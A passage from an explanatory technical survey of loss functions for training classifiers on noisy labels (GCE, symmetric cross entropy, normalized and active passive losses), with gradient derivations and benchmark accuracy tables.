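The truncated loss does not work from the first epoch. With ten classes, most label probabilities start near 0.10, so nearly every sample would fall below the threshold and the network would have almost nothing to learn from. A lower threshold would let more samples through, but at that stage the probabilities say little about which labels are right. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore replace direct training on the truncated loss with an alternating procedure:

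1. Train on all samples with ordinary GCE, for the first 40 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 80 of 150 on CIFAR-100.
2. Compute p_y for every training sample with the network from the epoch that had the best validation accuracy, and keep the samples that reach the threshold.
3. Train on the kept samples for ten epochs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends. Each pruning step scores the whole training set, so a discarded sample can return.

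This minimizes the truncated loss because the problem is equivalent to giving each sample a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimizing the sum of w × (L_q − 0.55) over both the weights and the network. For a fixed network, the best weight is 1 when the sample's loss is below 0.55 and 0 when it is above, which is the pruning step. For fixed weights, minimizing the sum is ordinary training on the kept samples. Alternating between the two steps can find the global minimum of some convex problems, but with a deep network we can expect to reach only a local one.

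This procedure already filters data, relying on the small-loss hypothesis. Huang and colleagues' defense against poisoned data also selects samples by a robust loss, but it keeps a fixed share of them instead of applying a fixed threshold. Both filters have to run before the network memorizes the wrong labels. If the network already gives "ship" a probability of 0.6 for the cat photograph, pruning keeps the photograph with its wrong label.

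### The 2018 experiments

Zhang and Sabuncu tested the losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained residual networks five times per setting, with q = 0.7 and k = 0.5. For asymmetric noise they moved labels to similar classes in the two ten-class datasets, for example from truck to automobile, and to the next class in the list for CIFAR-100. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

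| Dataset | Loss | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | CE | 93.24 | 92.09 | 90.29 | 86.20 | 89.82 |
| | MAE | 80.39 | 79.30 | 82.41 | 74.73 | 56.04 |
| | GCE | 93.35 | 92.58 | 91.30 | 88.01 | 89.53 |
| | Truncated GCE | 93.21 | 92.60 | 91.56 | 88.33 | 91.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | CE | 86.98 | 81.88 | 74.14 | 53.82 | 80.11 |
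| | MAE | 83.72 | 67.00 | 64.21 | 38.63 | 45.52 |
| | GCE | 89.83 | 87.13 | 82.54 | 64.07 | 76.74 |
| | Truncated GCE | 89.70 | 87.62 | 82.70 | 67.92 | 82.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | CE | 58.72 | 48.20 | 37.41 | 18.10 | 42.74 |
| | MAE | 15.80 | 9.03 | 7.74 | 3.76 | 8.20 |
| | GCE | 66.81 | 61.77 | 53.16 | 29.16 | 47.22 |
| | Truncated GCE | 67.61 | 62.64 | 54.04 | 29.60 | 47.66 |

Under symmetric noise, GCE beat cross entropy at every noise rate, by very little on Fashion-MNIST and by 8 to 16 points on CIFAR-100. At 40% asymmetric noise, it did worse than cross entropy on both ten-class datasets. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network may be confident in a wrong label when the two classes look alike, in which case p_y^q barely reduces that label's effect. Pruning helped most under this noise, adding 5.5 points on CIFAR-10.

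They also compared GCE with forward correction, which combines the network's probabilities with a table of noise rates before computing cross entropy. With the true rates, forward correction reached 70.82% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 40% asymmetric noise, against 47.66% for truncated GCE. A defender rarely knows those rates, however, and with estimated rates forward correction reached only 34.44%.

The accuracies in the table come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so cross entropy avoids most of the accuracy loss caused by late memorization. In a second test, on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a shallow network without data augmentation and reported the accuracy after the last of 100 epochs. The network trained with GCE had long been overfitting by then and reached 64.79%, hardly more than the 62.38% that an earlier study had reported for cross entropy, while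 MAE reached 74.31% and truncated GCE 79.12%. The results were similar when the noise consisted of CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels, none of which could be correct. GCE reached 71.10% and truncated GCE 79.55%.

GCE therefore delays memorization. In CIFAR-10 runs with a larger network, a higher q delayed overfitting longer, and at 20% noise the network never overfitted with q = 0.8. Noisier data needed a higher q to avoid overfitting. On clean data, however, raising q slowed training and lowered accuracy.

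### Later tests and the choice of q

Wang and colleagues compared GCE with cross entropy in 2025 on more kinds of noise, using an 8-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. They report the accuracy after the last epoch, in percent:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10, CE | CIFAR-10, GCE | CIFAR-100, CE | CIFAR-100, GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.47 | 89.08 | 71.00 | 64.07 |
| 40% symmetric noise | 58.51 | 83.68 | 38.03 | 58.03 |
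| 40% asymmetric noise | 73.70 | 69.12 | 41.53 | 41.94 |
| 40% input-dependent noise | 57.33 | 82.80 | 41.66 | 56.81 |
| Human labels (noisiest set) | 62.04 | 77.80 | 49.25 | 50.13 |

The theory above does not cover input-dependent noise, but GCE did nearly as well under it as under symmetric noise. On the human labels for CIFAR-100, GCE gained less than one point.

Part of GCE's advantage depends on how well experimenters tune cross entropy. Lemire Paquin and colleagues used the same two architectures but chose the weight decay separately for each loss. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, cross entropy reached 69.69% accuracy and GCE 74.28%, a gap of about 5 points, compared with the 25 that Wang and colleagues found. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, GCE improved from 56.42% to 64.09% when they kept the learning rate constant for most of training. They also list results for 50 classes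 of WebVision, a collection of images from web searches, where GCE was slightly worse than cross entropy, at 59.44% against 61.20%.

The best q also varies with the network and the number of classes. Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, trained classifiers to distinguish 2,731 signs. With that many classes, the initial factor K^(−q) is 0.45 at q = 0.1, 0.04 at q = 0.4 and 0.004 at q = 0.7. At 20% symmetric noise, one network reached 46.2% accuracy with q = 0.4, compared with 36.2% for cross entropy, but did worse than cross entropy with q = 0.1. Another network failed to converge at q = 0.4 but beat cross entropy by 6.5 points at q = 0.1. GCE's accuracy also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points for the first network against 0.4 for cross entropy. Choosing q is hard for someone who cannot measure the noise rate and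 has no clean samples for validation.

### The minimax version

GCE is not convex in the logits, because the softmax makes it nearly flat where p_y is small. Bondugula and colleagues blame this for its underfitting on complex datasets, and in March 2026 they published a version that is convex. It replaces the softmax with a function that depends on q (they write β for 1/q):

p_k = max(0, 1 + q(z_k + φ))^(1/q)

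The number φ makes the probabilities add up to one. For q strictly between 0 and 1, φ has no closed form, so the algorithm finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The training loss is −z_y − φ, plus a penalty on large weights. As q approaches 0, the function becomes the softmax and the loss becomes cross entropy.

The name comes from the derivation, in which the classifier minimizes the highest expected GCE over all distributions whose average features are close to those of the training samples. If the true distribution is among them, the minimum is an upper bound on the average of 1 − p_y.

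The new loss treats mislabeled samples differently from GCE. Its gradient is that of cross entropy with each probability p_k replaced by a flatter one, proportional to p_k^(1−q). If the network gives the cat photograph the same probabilities as before and q is 0.7, the gradient on the labeled logit is −0.75 for "cat" and −0.92 for "ship". The wrong label again has slightly more effect than the right one, compared with 4.5 times as much under cross entropy. The minimax version thus lacks GCE's strong discount for implausible labels, but its gradients do not vanish at the start of training. With unlimited data and a fully flexible network, its best prediction is the same as GCE's.

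Bondugula and colleagues chose q by cross-validation and measured accuracy and calibration error, both in percent, at 40% symmetric noise. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Accuracy, CE | Accuracy, GCE | Accuracy, minimax | Calibration error, GCE | Calibration error, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.40 | 89.74 | 88.65 | 8.63 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.31 | 83.80 | 83.49 | 12.95 | 12.15 |
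| SVHN | 90.88 | 92.84 | 92.92 | 5.27 | 3.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.32 | 51.37 | 52.65 | 37.16 | 23.54 |

The two versions are about equally accurate, with GCE slightly ahead on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the minimax version ahead on CIFAR-100. The minimax version's probabilities are better calibrated than GCE's on all four datasets, although on CIFAR-100 cross entropy has a much lower calibration error (6.06%) than either.

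Its advantage was clearer on WebVision and on Clothing-1M, a set of a million shopping images with noisy labels, where GCE underfitted. Both versions used a fixed q of about 0.71 in those tests. A high q slows GCE down when there are many classes, so a lower value might have narrowed the gap.

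## Symmetric cross entropy

Symmetric cross entropy (SCE), which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, adds a multiple of MAE to cross entropy, whereas GCE moves between the two losses by changing an exponent. They started from the observation that models trained with cross entropy on noisy labels learn some classes much worse than others, not from MAE. Huang and colleagues later chose SCE for the filtering step of their backdoor defense.

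### Easy and hard classes

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and tracked the test accuracy of each class over 120 epochs. By the end, accuracy was above 90% for class 6 (frogs, in the dataset's usual numbering) but only about 60% for class 3 (cats). With clean labels, the classes also started far apart, but the differences had mostly disappeared by epoch 100. With noisy labels, frogs and other easy classes lost accuracy between epochs 50 and 100 as the network began to fit wrong labels, while birds and cats stayed up to 20 points below the accuracy they reached with clean labels. Wang and colleagues call this class-biased learning and conclude that cross entropy loses more accuracy by under-learning the hard classes than by overfitting the easy ones.

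They also examined the cat images whose labels were still correct. The network gave "cat" an average probability of only about 0.5, which they interpret as insufficient learning. But at 40% noise, even a network that had learned to minimize cross entropy perfectly would give "cat" a probability of only 0.6. The low accuracy on cats is better evidence of insufficient learning, because such a network would still rank "cat" first.

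### Exchanging the label and the prediction

Let q_k be 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class. Cross entropy is then −(q_1 log p_1 + … + q_K log p_K), which treats the label as the truth and penalizes predictions that differ from it. Wang and colleagues argue that when labels may be wrong, the prediction also carries information about the true class, so the loss should include a term with the two roles exchanged. This is reverse cross entropy (RCE):

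RCE = −(p_1 log q_1 + … + p_K log q_K)

The labeled class contributes nothing, because log 1 is zero. Every other class contributes a multiple of log 0, which is minus infinity. A softmax gives each class some probability, so the loss would be infinite for every prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore replace log 0 with a negative constant A. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p_y, which leaves:

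RCE = −A(1 − p_y)

This is MAE up to scale. The two are identical at A = −2, and RCE is twice MAE at A = −4, the value in the main experiments. Summed over all K labels, RCE always gives −A(K − 1), or 36 with ten classes and A = −4. It is therefore a symmetric loss, and the noise-tolerance theorem applies to it. It can also serve alone as a score for separating suspect samples from the rest. But RCE trains as slowly as MAE, so SCE combines it with cross entropy:

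SCE = α CE + β RCE = −α log p_y − βA(1 − p_y)

The RCE term favors labels to which the network already assigns reasonable probability, and the cross-entropy term keeps the network learning from samples whose label probability is still low.

### The gradient

RCE is −A/2 times MAE, and the gradient of MAE is 2p_y times that of cross entropy. The gradient of RCE is therefore −A p_y times that of cross entropy, so on every logit:

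gradient of SCE = (α − βA p_y) × gradient of cross entropy

Since A is negative, the factor for SCE grows with p_y and never falls below α. The corresponding factor for GCE, p_y^q, goes to zero for implausible labels.

The gradient of RCE with respect to the labeled logit is A p_y(1 − p_y). RCE therefore adds most to the gradient at p_y = 0.5, where its contribution has size −A/4 (1 when A = −4), and almost nothing when p_y is close to zero or one. The table gives the gradients with respect to the labeled logit for the earlier cat photograph, with the weights that Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100.

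| Loss | Label "cat" | Label "ship" | Effect of right label relative to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | −0.220 | −0.986 | 0.22 |
| RCE, A = −4 | −0.686 | −0.056 | 12.2 |
| SCE, CIFAR-10 weights (α = 0.1, β = 1) | −0.708 | −0.155 | 4.6 |
| SCE, CIFAR-100 weights (α = 6, β = 0.1) | −1.388 | −5.920 | 0.23 |

With the CIFAR-10 weights, SCE discounts the wrong label about as strongly as GCE does at q = 0.7, but with the CIFAR-100 weights it treats the two labels almost exactly as cross entropy does.

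SCE strengthens right labels relative to wrong ones, which explains the benefit for hard classes better than the account Wang and colleagues give. Take a difficult cat image to which the network assigns probability 0.5 for "cat" and about 0.056 for each other class. Under cross entropy, the gradient on the labeled logit is −0.50 for the right label and −0.94 for a wrong one. Under SCE with the CIFAR-10 weights, it is −1.05 for the right label and −0.30 for a wrong one, so the correct labels can now make the network confident. Wang and colleagues instead say that SCE speeds up learning on samples with p_y below 0.5 and slows it down on those above, but the RCE gradient is the same size at 0.2 as at 0.8, and it never slows learning down.

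The per-class results fit this account. At 40% noise, SCE narrowed class accuracies to a range of 75% to 95%, and the average predicted probability of "cat" for correctly labeled cats rose to 0.95.

### What "symmetric" means in the name

The name refers to using cross entropy in both directions, just as the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence adds the divergences of two distributions from each other. SCE is not a symmetric loss in the sense of the noise-tolerance theorem, because its sum over all labels varies with the prediction. With ten classes and the CIFAR-10 weights, the sum is 39.6 for the prediction on the cat photograph and 38.3 for a uniform prediction, and it has no upper limit. The theorem covers only the RCE term. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) therefore describe SCE as "only partially robust" in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, which shares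 two main authors with the paper that introduced SCE.

How far SCE falls short of full noise tolerance depends on its weights. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the prediction that minimizes expected loss for a photograph that is certainly a cat gives "cat" a probability of 98.2% under the CIFAR-10 weights and about 61% under the CIFAR-100 weights. Under cross entropy alone, the figure is 60%.

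### Choosing α, β and A

β and A enter the loss only as a product, so β = 1 with A = −4 is the same loss as β = 2 with A = −2. That leaves two choices. The ratio −βA/α determines how strongly the loss favors plausible labels, and the overall size of the loss acts much like the learning rate. Wang and colleagues used these settings, all with A = −4:

| Dataset | α | β | −βA/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1 | 400 |
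| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 1 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric noise | 0.1 | 5 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

They chose a large α for CIFAR-100 because networks converge slowly on it, at the price of most of the protection that RCE provides.

"Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels" varied α from 0.01 to 1 and A from −2 to −8 on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise. The network overfitted more with α at 0.5 or 1, and it learned slowly with α at 0.01, as it does with RCE alone. Changing A made little difference with α at 0.1 and had a mild effect with α at 1.

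In an ablation at the same noise rate, Wang and colleagues tested the two terms separately. Cross entropy alone overfitted, and multiplying it by five made the overfitting worse. RCE alone did not overfit, even when scaled up, but it converged slowly. The combination was far more accurate than either term, so the gain on CIFAR-10 does not come merely from a larger loss.

*Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) objects that users have to find α and β by trial and error because they do not know the noise level in advance. For example, choosing the separate settings for 40% asymmetric noise requires knowing the noise's type and rate.

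### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues compared SCE with cross entropy, GCE and four other methods, averaging five runs per setting. They used a 4-layer network for MNIST, the 8-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-44 for CIFAR-100. For asymmetric noise, they moved labels between similar classes, such as from deer to horse. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
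|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CE | 99.02 | 69.56 | 46.54 | 21.77 | 81.10 |
| | GCE | 99.04 | 97.17 | 79.65 | 31.55 | 81.26 |
| | SCE | 99.32 | 98.97 | 97.40 | 65.02 | 98.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CE | 89.26 | 78.70 | 66.62 | 34.80 | 78.51 |
| | GCE | 86.76 | 82.42 | 75.20 | 40.81 | 75.32 |
| | SCE | 89.28 | 85.34 | 80.07 | 53.81 | 80.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | CE | 64.34 | 50.82 | 25.39 | 5.27 | 61.85 |
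| | GCE | 64.43 | 53.25 | 36.16 | 8.43 | 61.69 |
| | SCE | 66.75 | 53.69 | 41.47 | 15.00 | 63.10 |

SCE was the most accurate of the three losses in every column, and unlike GCE, it lost no accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. Its lead was largest under heavy symmetric noise.

The asymmetric results look better than they are because only some classes received wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues swapped labels between two of the five classes in each group of similar classes, so a nominal rate of 40% made about 16% of all labels wrong, and cross entropy lost only 2.5 points of accuracy. When Ma and colleagues changed labels in all 100 classes at the same nominal rate, accuracy fell to 41.68% with cross entropy and 42.19% with SCE.

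On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, forward correction with the true noise rates reached 85.73% accuracy, higher than SCE. Adding the RCE term to forward correction raised its accuracy slightly, to 86.22%. At 60% symmetric noise, adding the term raised accuracy from 73.59% to 79.64%.

Wang and colleagues tested SCE on real label noise using Clothing-1M, where about 38% of the labels are wrong and similar garments, such as knitwear and sweaters, are often confused. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and reached 71.02% accuracy with SCE, 69.75% with GCE and 68.80% with cross entropy.

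### Later tests

Three other groups have repeated the comparison with an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The table shows test accuracy in percent at 60% symmetric noise.

| Experiment | CIFAR-10, CE | CIFAR-10, SCE | CIFAR-100, CE | CIFAR-100, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | 66.62 | 80.07 | 25.39 | 41.47 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2020 | 40.90 | 66.08 | 22.15 | 22.35 |
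| Lemire Paquin and colleagues, 2026 | 51.88 | 79.80 | 29.03 | 30.58 |
| Hu and Ma, 2026 | 38.80 | 61.09 | 23.00 | 22.48 |

The advantage on CIFAR-10 holds in all of them, but SCE's accuracy varies by 19 points. Weight decay probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.005, while Ma and colleagues used a value 50 times smaller, which restrains memorization less. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned it for each loss and nearly matched the 2019 result. At 80% noise, however, their SCE networks reached only 22.43% accuracy, compared with 32.59% for cross entropy.

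On CIFAR-100, the advantage almost disappears. This is expected, since a loss with α = 6 and β = 0.1 is nearly pure cross entropy. The 16-point gain in 2019 may therefore have come more from the scale of the loss than from the RCE term. Multiplying cross entropy by six has the same effect as raising the learning rate sixfold and cutting weight decay to a sixth, and the 2019 experiments used strong weight decay. The ablation can't confirm or rule this out, because Wang and colleagues ran it only on CIFAR-10.

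Results on real label errors are similarly mixed. On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, Hu and Ma measured 73.66% for SCE against 61.82% for cross entropy. On the human labels for CIFAR-100, SCE was slightly worse, at 48.50% against 49.68%. On the 50-class WebVision subset, Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured 68.00% for SCE against 61.20% for cross entropy.

SCE can also work with many classes if α is small. In their sign-recognition experiments with 2,731 classes, Shitara and Ochiai used the CIFAR-10 values of α and β for three networks at noise rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. With noisy labels, SCE beat cross entropy by 2.4 to 8.6 points, and unlike GCE, it worked with the same settings for all three networks. They attribute this to the cross-entropy term, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. At the start of training with 2,731 classes, the factor α − βA p_y is about 0.10, compared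 with 0.004 for GCE at q = 0.7.

Training can still fail with the cross-entropy term. With α = 6 and β = 1, which gives cross entropy far more weight, accuracy fell below 0.2% at every noise rate. As with GCE, results also varied widely between runs. At 20% noise, the standard deviation for one network was 3.7 points, and repeating an SCE run with the same random seed could change accuracy by up to 9.4 points.

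Researchers have since adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labels. Byun and Perrault (2024), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks and Model Scales*, point out that an error in the reward can make a bad action look good, which misleads the model much as a wrong label does. They added a reverse term to PPO, a standard training algorithm. The modified version scored higher than ordinary PPO in 16 of 22 Atari games, and in 19 of 22 when they flipped 10% of the rewards. They also used it to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. A judge model preferred these summaries to the reference texts 52.5% of the time, compared with 43.25% for ordinary PPO.

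## Normalized losses and active passive loss

SCE is not fully noise-tolerant because one of its two terms, cross entropy, is not symmetric. In 2020, Ma and colleagues made cross entropy symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all labels. Normalized cross entropy trains poorly by itself, so they paired it with MAE or RCE and called the combination active passive loss (APL).

### Dividing a loss by its sum

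Any nonnegative loss L has a normalized version:

L_norm(f(x), y) = L(f(x), y) / (L(f(x), 1) + … + L(f(x), K))

The denominator doesn't depend on the sample's label, so adding up the normalized loss over all K labels divides the sum of the losses by itself and gives 1. This is the symmetry condition with C = 1, so every normalized loss tolerates symmetric noise at rates below (K − 1)/K.

For cross entropy, the minus signs cancel and leave normalized cross entropy (NCE):

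NCE = log p_y / (log p_1 + … + log p_K)

The table gives the losses for a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over three classes.

| Label | CE | NCE | MAE | Normalized MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.357 | 0.084 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Class 2 | 1.609 | 0.377 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Class 3 | 2.303 | 0.539 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 4.269 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With a uniform prediction, the sum for cross entropy would drop to 3.296 and the other three would stay the same. MAE and RCE already have constant sums, so normalizing only rescales them, and both become (1 − p_y)/(K − 1).

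Ma and colleagues also state a guarantee for asymmetric noise, under the conditions that Ghosh and colleagues used. One condition, which Ma and colleagues say a typical loss easily satisfies, is that no value of the normalized loss exceeds 1/(K − 1). Normalized MAE meets this condition, but NCE doesn't, since the limit with three classes is 0.5 and the table has an NCE of 0.539 for class 3. The proof therefore doesn't cover NCE or the combinations that contain it under asymmetric noise.

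The gradient shows how NCE resists a wrong label. For the earlier example of a cat photograph labeled "ship", the cross-entropy gradient on the cat logit is +0.780, so the update lowers that logit sharply. Under NCE the gradient is about −0.0003. The update still raises the ship logit, but it lowers the logits of the other eight classes and leaves the cat logit almost unchanged.

### Why NCE is not enough

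On CIFAR-10, normalization makes cross entropy more robust to label noise. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* reports last-epoch accuracies of 62.47% for NCE and 38.80% for cross entropy at 60% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, however, NCE reached only 14.66%, against 22.64% for cross entropy. NCE also trailed with clean labels, at 29.95% against 70.93%, so its low accuracy on CIFAR-100 is due to underfitting rather than noise.

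Ma and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2020. In their CIFAR-100 runs at 60% noise, cross entropy overfitted after about 25 epochs. NCE never overfitted but ended up less accurate, and MAE and RCE failed to converge. *Active Negative Loss* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 3.63% for MAE, where guessing would give 1%.

One cause is that the gradient is small. In an untrained network that gives every class the same probability, the gradient of NCE is that of cross entropy divided by K log K, where K is the number of classes. This divisor is 23 for ten classes and 461 for a hundred. But small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because when Ma and colleagues multiplied the losses by constants to compensate, NCE improved only slightly on CIFAR-100, and MAE and RCE still did not converge.

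"Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels" attributes the underfitting of normalized cross entropy (NCE) to its denominator. NCE has the form P/(P + Q), where P is the cross entropy for the given label and Q is the sum of the cross entropies for all the other labels. The loss can fall because Q rises while p_y, the probability of the given label, stays fixed, in which case the network has learned nothing about the label. The paper also says that Q is highest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally, but Q is lowest there. With three classes and p_y fixed at 0.7, NCE is 0.086 if the other two classes get 0.15 each, and 0.042 if they get 0.299 and 0.001. The network can thus lower its loss by pushing the probability of one unlikely class toward zero.

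This can even give a wrong prediction a lower loss than a correct one. Suppose the label is class 1 and the network predicts (0.4, 0.6, 0.000001). It has picked the wrong class, yet its NCE is 0.060, lower than the 0.084 for the correct prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The noise-tolerance theorem guarantees only that symmetric noise preserves the ranking of classifiers by their loss, whether or not that ranking was good to begin with.

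### Active and passive losses

To find a suitable partner for NCE, Ma and colleagues sorted losses into two types. They write a loss as a sum of one term per class, ℓ(f(x), 1) + … + ℓ(f(x), K), and define:

- A loss is active if, for every sample, ℓ(f(x), k) = 0 for all classes k other than the label y.
- A loss is passive if, for every sample, ℓ(f(x), k) ≠ 0 for at least one class k other than y.

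An active loss explicitly raises only the probability of the labeled class, while a passive loss also explicitly lowers the probability of at least one other class. Cross entropy is active because its only nonzero term is −log p_y. Focal loss is also active; it multiplies cross entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ to put less weight on samples the network already classifies well. MAE is passive because it adds 1 − p_y for the labeled class and p_k for each of the others.

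| Active | Passive |
|---|---|
| Cross entropy | MAE |
| Normalized cross entropy | Normalized MAE |
| Focal loss | RCE |
| Normalized focal loss | Normalized RCE |

The word "explicitly" matters because softmax probabilities sum to one, so any loss that raises p_y must also lower the probability of at least one other class. The distinction also depends on how one writes the formula. Ma and colleagues classify GCE as active, but at q = 1 it is half of MAE, a passive loss. The terms "active" and "passive" are therefore a guide to which losses to combine rather than a property of the losses themselves.

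### Combining the two

APL is a weighted sum of one loss of each type:

APL = α × (active loss) + β × (passive loss), with α and β above 0

Both parts of APL must be symmetric. If their sums over all labels are the constants C₁ and C₂, the sum for APL is αC₁ + βC₂, which is also constant, so the theorem for symmetric noise applies whatever the weights. If just one part's sum varied, the total would vary too and the theorem would not apply. NCE+RCE is SCE with its cross-entropy term normalized.

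The requirement is sufficient for noise tolerance but not necessary. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, prove that a family of losses that includes cross entropy is robust to symmetric noise without being symmetric. They describe the family as a special case of APL. Their result, like a similar one by Olmin and Lindsten, concerns the ideal classifier, not the one that training reaches.

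The passive part makes up for the weakness of NCE. In the three-class example, MAE is 0.6 for the correct prediction, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and 1.2 for the wrong one, (0.4, 0.6, 0.000001). With both weights at 1, NCE+MAE is 0.68 for the first and 1.26 for the second, so the correct prediction again has the lower loss.

NCE in turn compensates for the weakness of MAE, whose gradient almost vanishes when the label probability p_y is low. NCE provides more of the gradient at the start of training, and RCE provides more once the label has become plausible. With 100 classes and the weights that Ma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-100, NCE initially contributes about 0.021 to the gradient on the labeled logit and RCE only 0.004. Once p_y reaches 0.5, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes, NCE contributes 0.011 and RCE 0.100.

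To check that the mix of types matters, Ma and colleagues also tested a pair of active losses and a pair of passive ones. Both pairs underfitted, while the active-passive pairs did not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the passive pair was MAE+RCE, which is MAE multiplied by three, and the active pair was NCE with the closely related normalized focal loss. The experiment shows that combining two different losses worked better than combining two similar ones.

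NCE+MAE and NCE+RCE are the same loss with different weights, because RCE is twice MAE at A = −4. Both have the form α NCE + c(1 − p_y). The table shows the weights from the 2020 experiments.

| Dataset | Classes | α, β for NCE+MAE | c/α | α, β for NCE+RCE | c/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1, 100 | 200 | 1, 100 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10, 0.1 | 0.02 | 10, 0.1 | 0.04 |
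| WebVision | 50 | 50, 1 | 0.04 | 50, 0.1 | 0.008 |

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues tried 12 combinations of α (0.1 to 10) and β (0.1 to 100) for NCE+RCE at 60% symmetric noise. They picked the best on held-out training data and reused the weights for the other versions of APL. They conclude that complex datasets need more of the active loss and less of the passive one. The best β/α for NCE+RCE differs by a factor of 50,000 between MNIST and WebVision. The number of classes explains only part of this, because the ratio differs by a factor of 100 between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. A defender who can't trust the labels has no obvious way to find the right value on a new dataset. The noise rate seems to matter less, since one setting worked from 20% to 80%.

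### The 2020 experiments

Ma and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, with three runs per setting. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CE | 90.36 | 60.28 | 40.90 | 19.65 | 75.00 |
| | GCE | 89.38 | 83.33 | 72.00 | 29.08 | 74.98 |
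| | SCE | 91.30 | 82.06 | 66.08 | 30.69 | 78.20 |
| | NCE+MAE | 88.83 | 84.19 | 77.61 | 49.62 | 78.23 |
| | NCE+RCE | 90.76 | 86.02 | 79.78 | 52.71 | 79.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | CE | 70.89 | 41.40 | 22.15 | 7.58 | 41.68 |
| | GCE | 69.00 | 58.94 | 45.18 | 16.18 | 41.49 |
| | SCE | 70.38 | 39.99 | 22.35 | 7.57 | 42.19 |
| | NCE+MAE | 68.75 | 59.22 | 48.06 | 25.50 | 47.22 |
| | NCE+RCE | 69.02 | 59.48 | 47.12 | 25.80 | 46.79 |

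On CIFAR-100, APL's lead over GCE grows from at most half a point at 40% symmetric noise to more than 9 points at 80%. On clean CIFAR-100, APL is about two points behind cross entropy. At 40% asymmetric noise, where its guarantee does not strictly hold, APL still beats the older losses by about 5 points on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.4 on CIFAR-10.

GCE can also be normalized, which gives (1 − p_y^q)/(K − (p_1^q + … + p_K^q)). On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, plain GCE reached 29.08% accuracy, normalized GCE combined with MAE reached 50.55%, and normalized GCE combined with RCE reached 44.69%. With 40% asymmetric noise, the RCE combination did worse than plain GCE, at 71.65% against 74.98%.

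To test the losses on real label errors, Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the first 50 classes of WebVision and evaluated it on ImageNet's validation images for those classes. NCE+RCE reached 62.64% accuracy and NCE+MAE 62.36%, compared with 61.76% for SCE, 58.88% for cross entropy and 53.68% for GCE. Both combinations beat SCE by less than one percentage point, a far smaller lead than under heavy artificial noise.

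### Active negative loss: a new passive part

In *Active Negative Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), Ye, Li and colleagues point out that every passive loss available to APL is a multiple of MAE. Like Zhang and Sabuncu, they object that MAE treats all samples equally, but this argument leaves out the softmax.

They keep the normalized active loss and build a new passive loss from cross entropy in three steps:

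1. Leave out the labeled class and sum over all the others, as in complementary-label learning, where a label names a class that the input does not belong to.
2. Flip the loss. Cross entropy −log p_k falls as p_k rises, so they replace it with A + log p_k, which rises with p_k. Here A is the largest value the loss can take. They cap probabilities from below at 10⁻⁷, which makes A about 16.1 (this A is unrelated to the one in RCE).
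3. Normalize the result by its sum over all labels.

Up to a constant factor, this gives normalized negative cross entropy (NNCE), and active negative loss (ANL) puts it in the place of MAE:

NNCE = 1 − (A + log p_y) / ((A + log p_1) + … + (A + log p_K))

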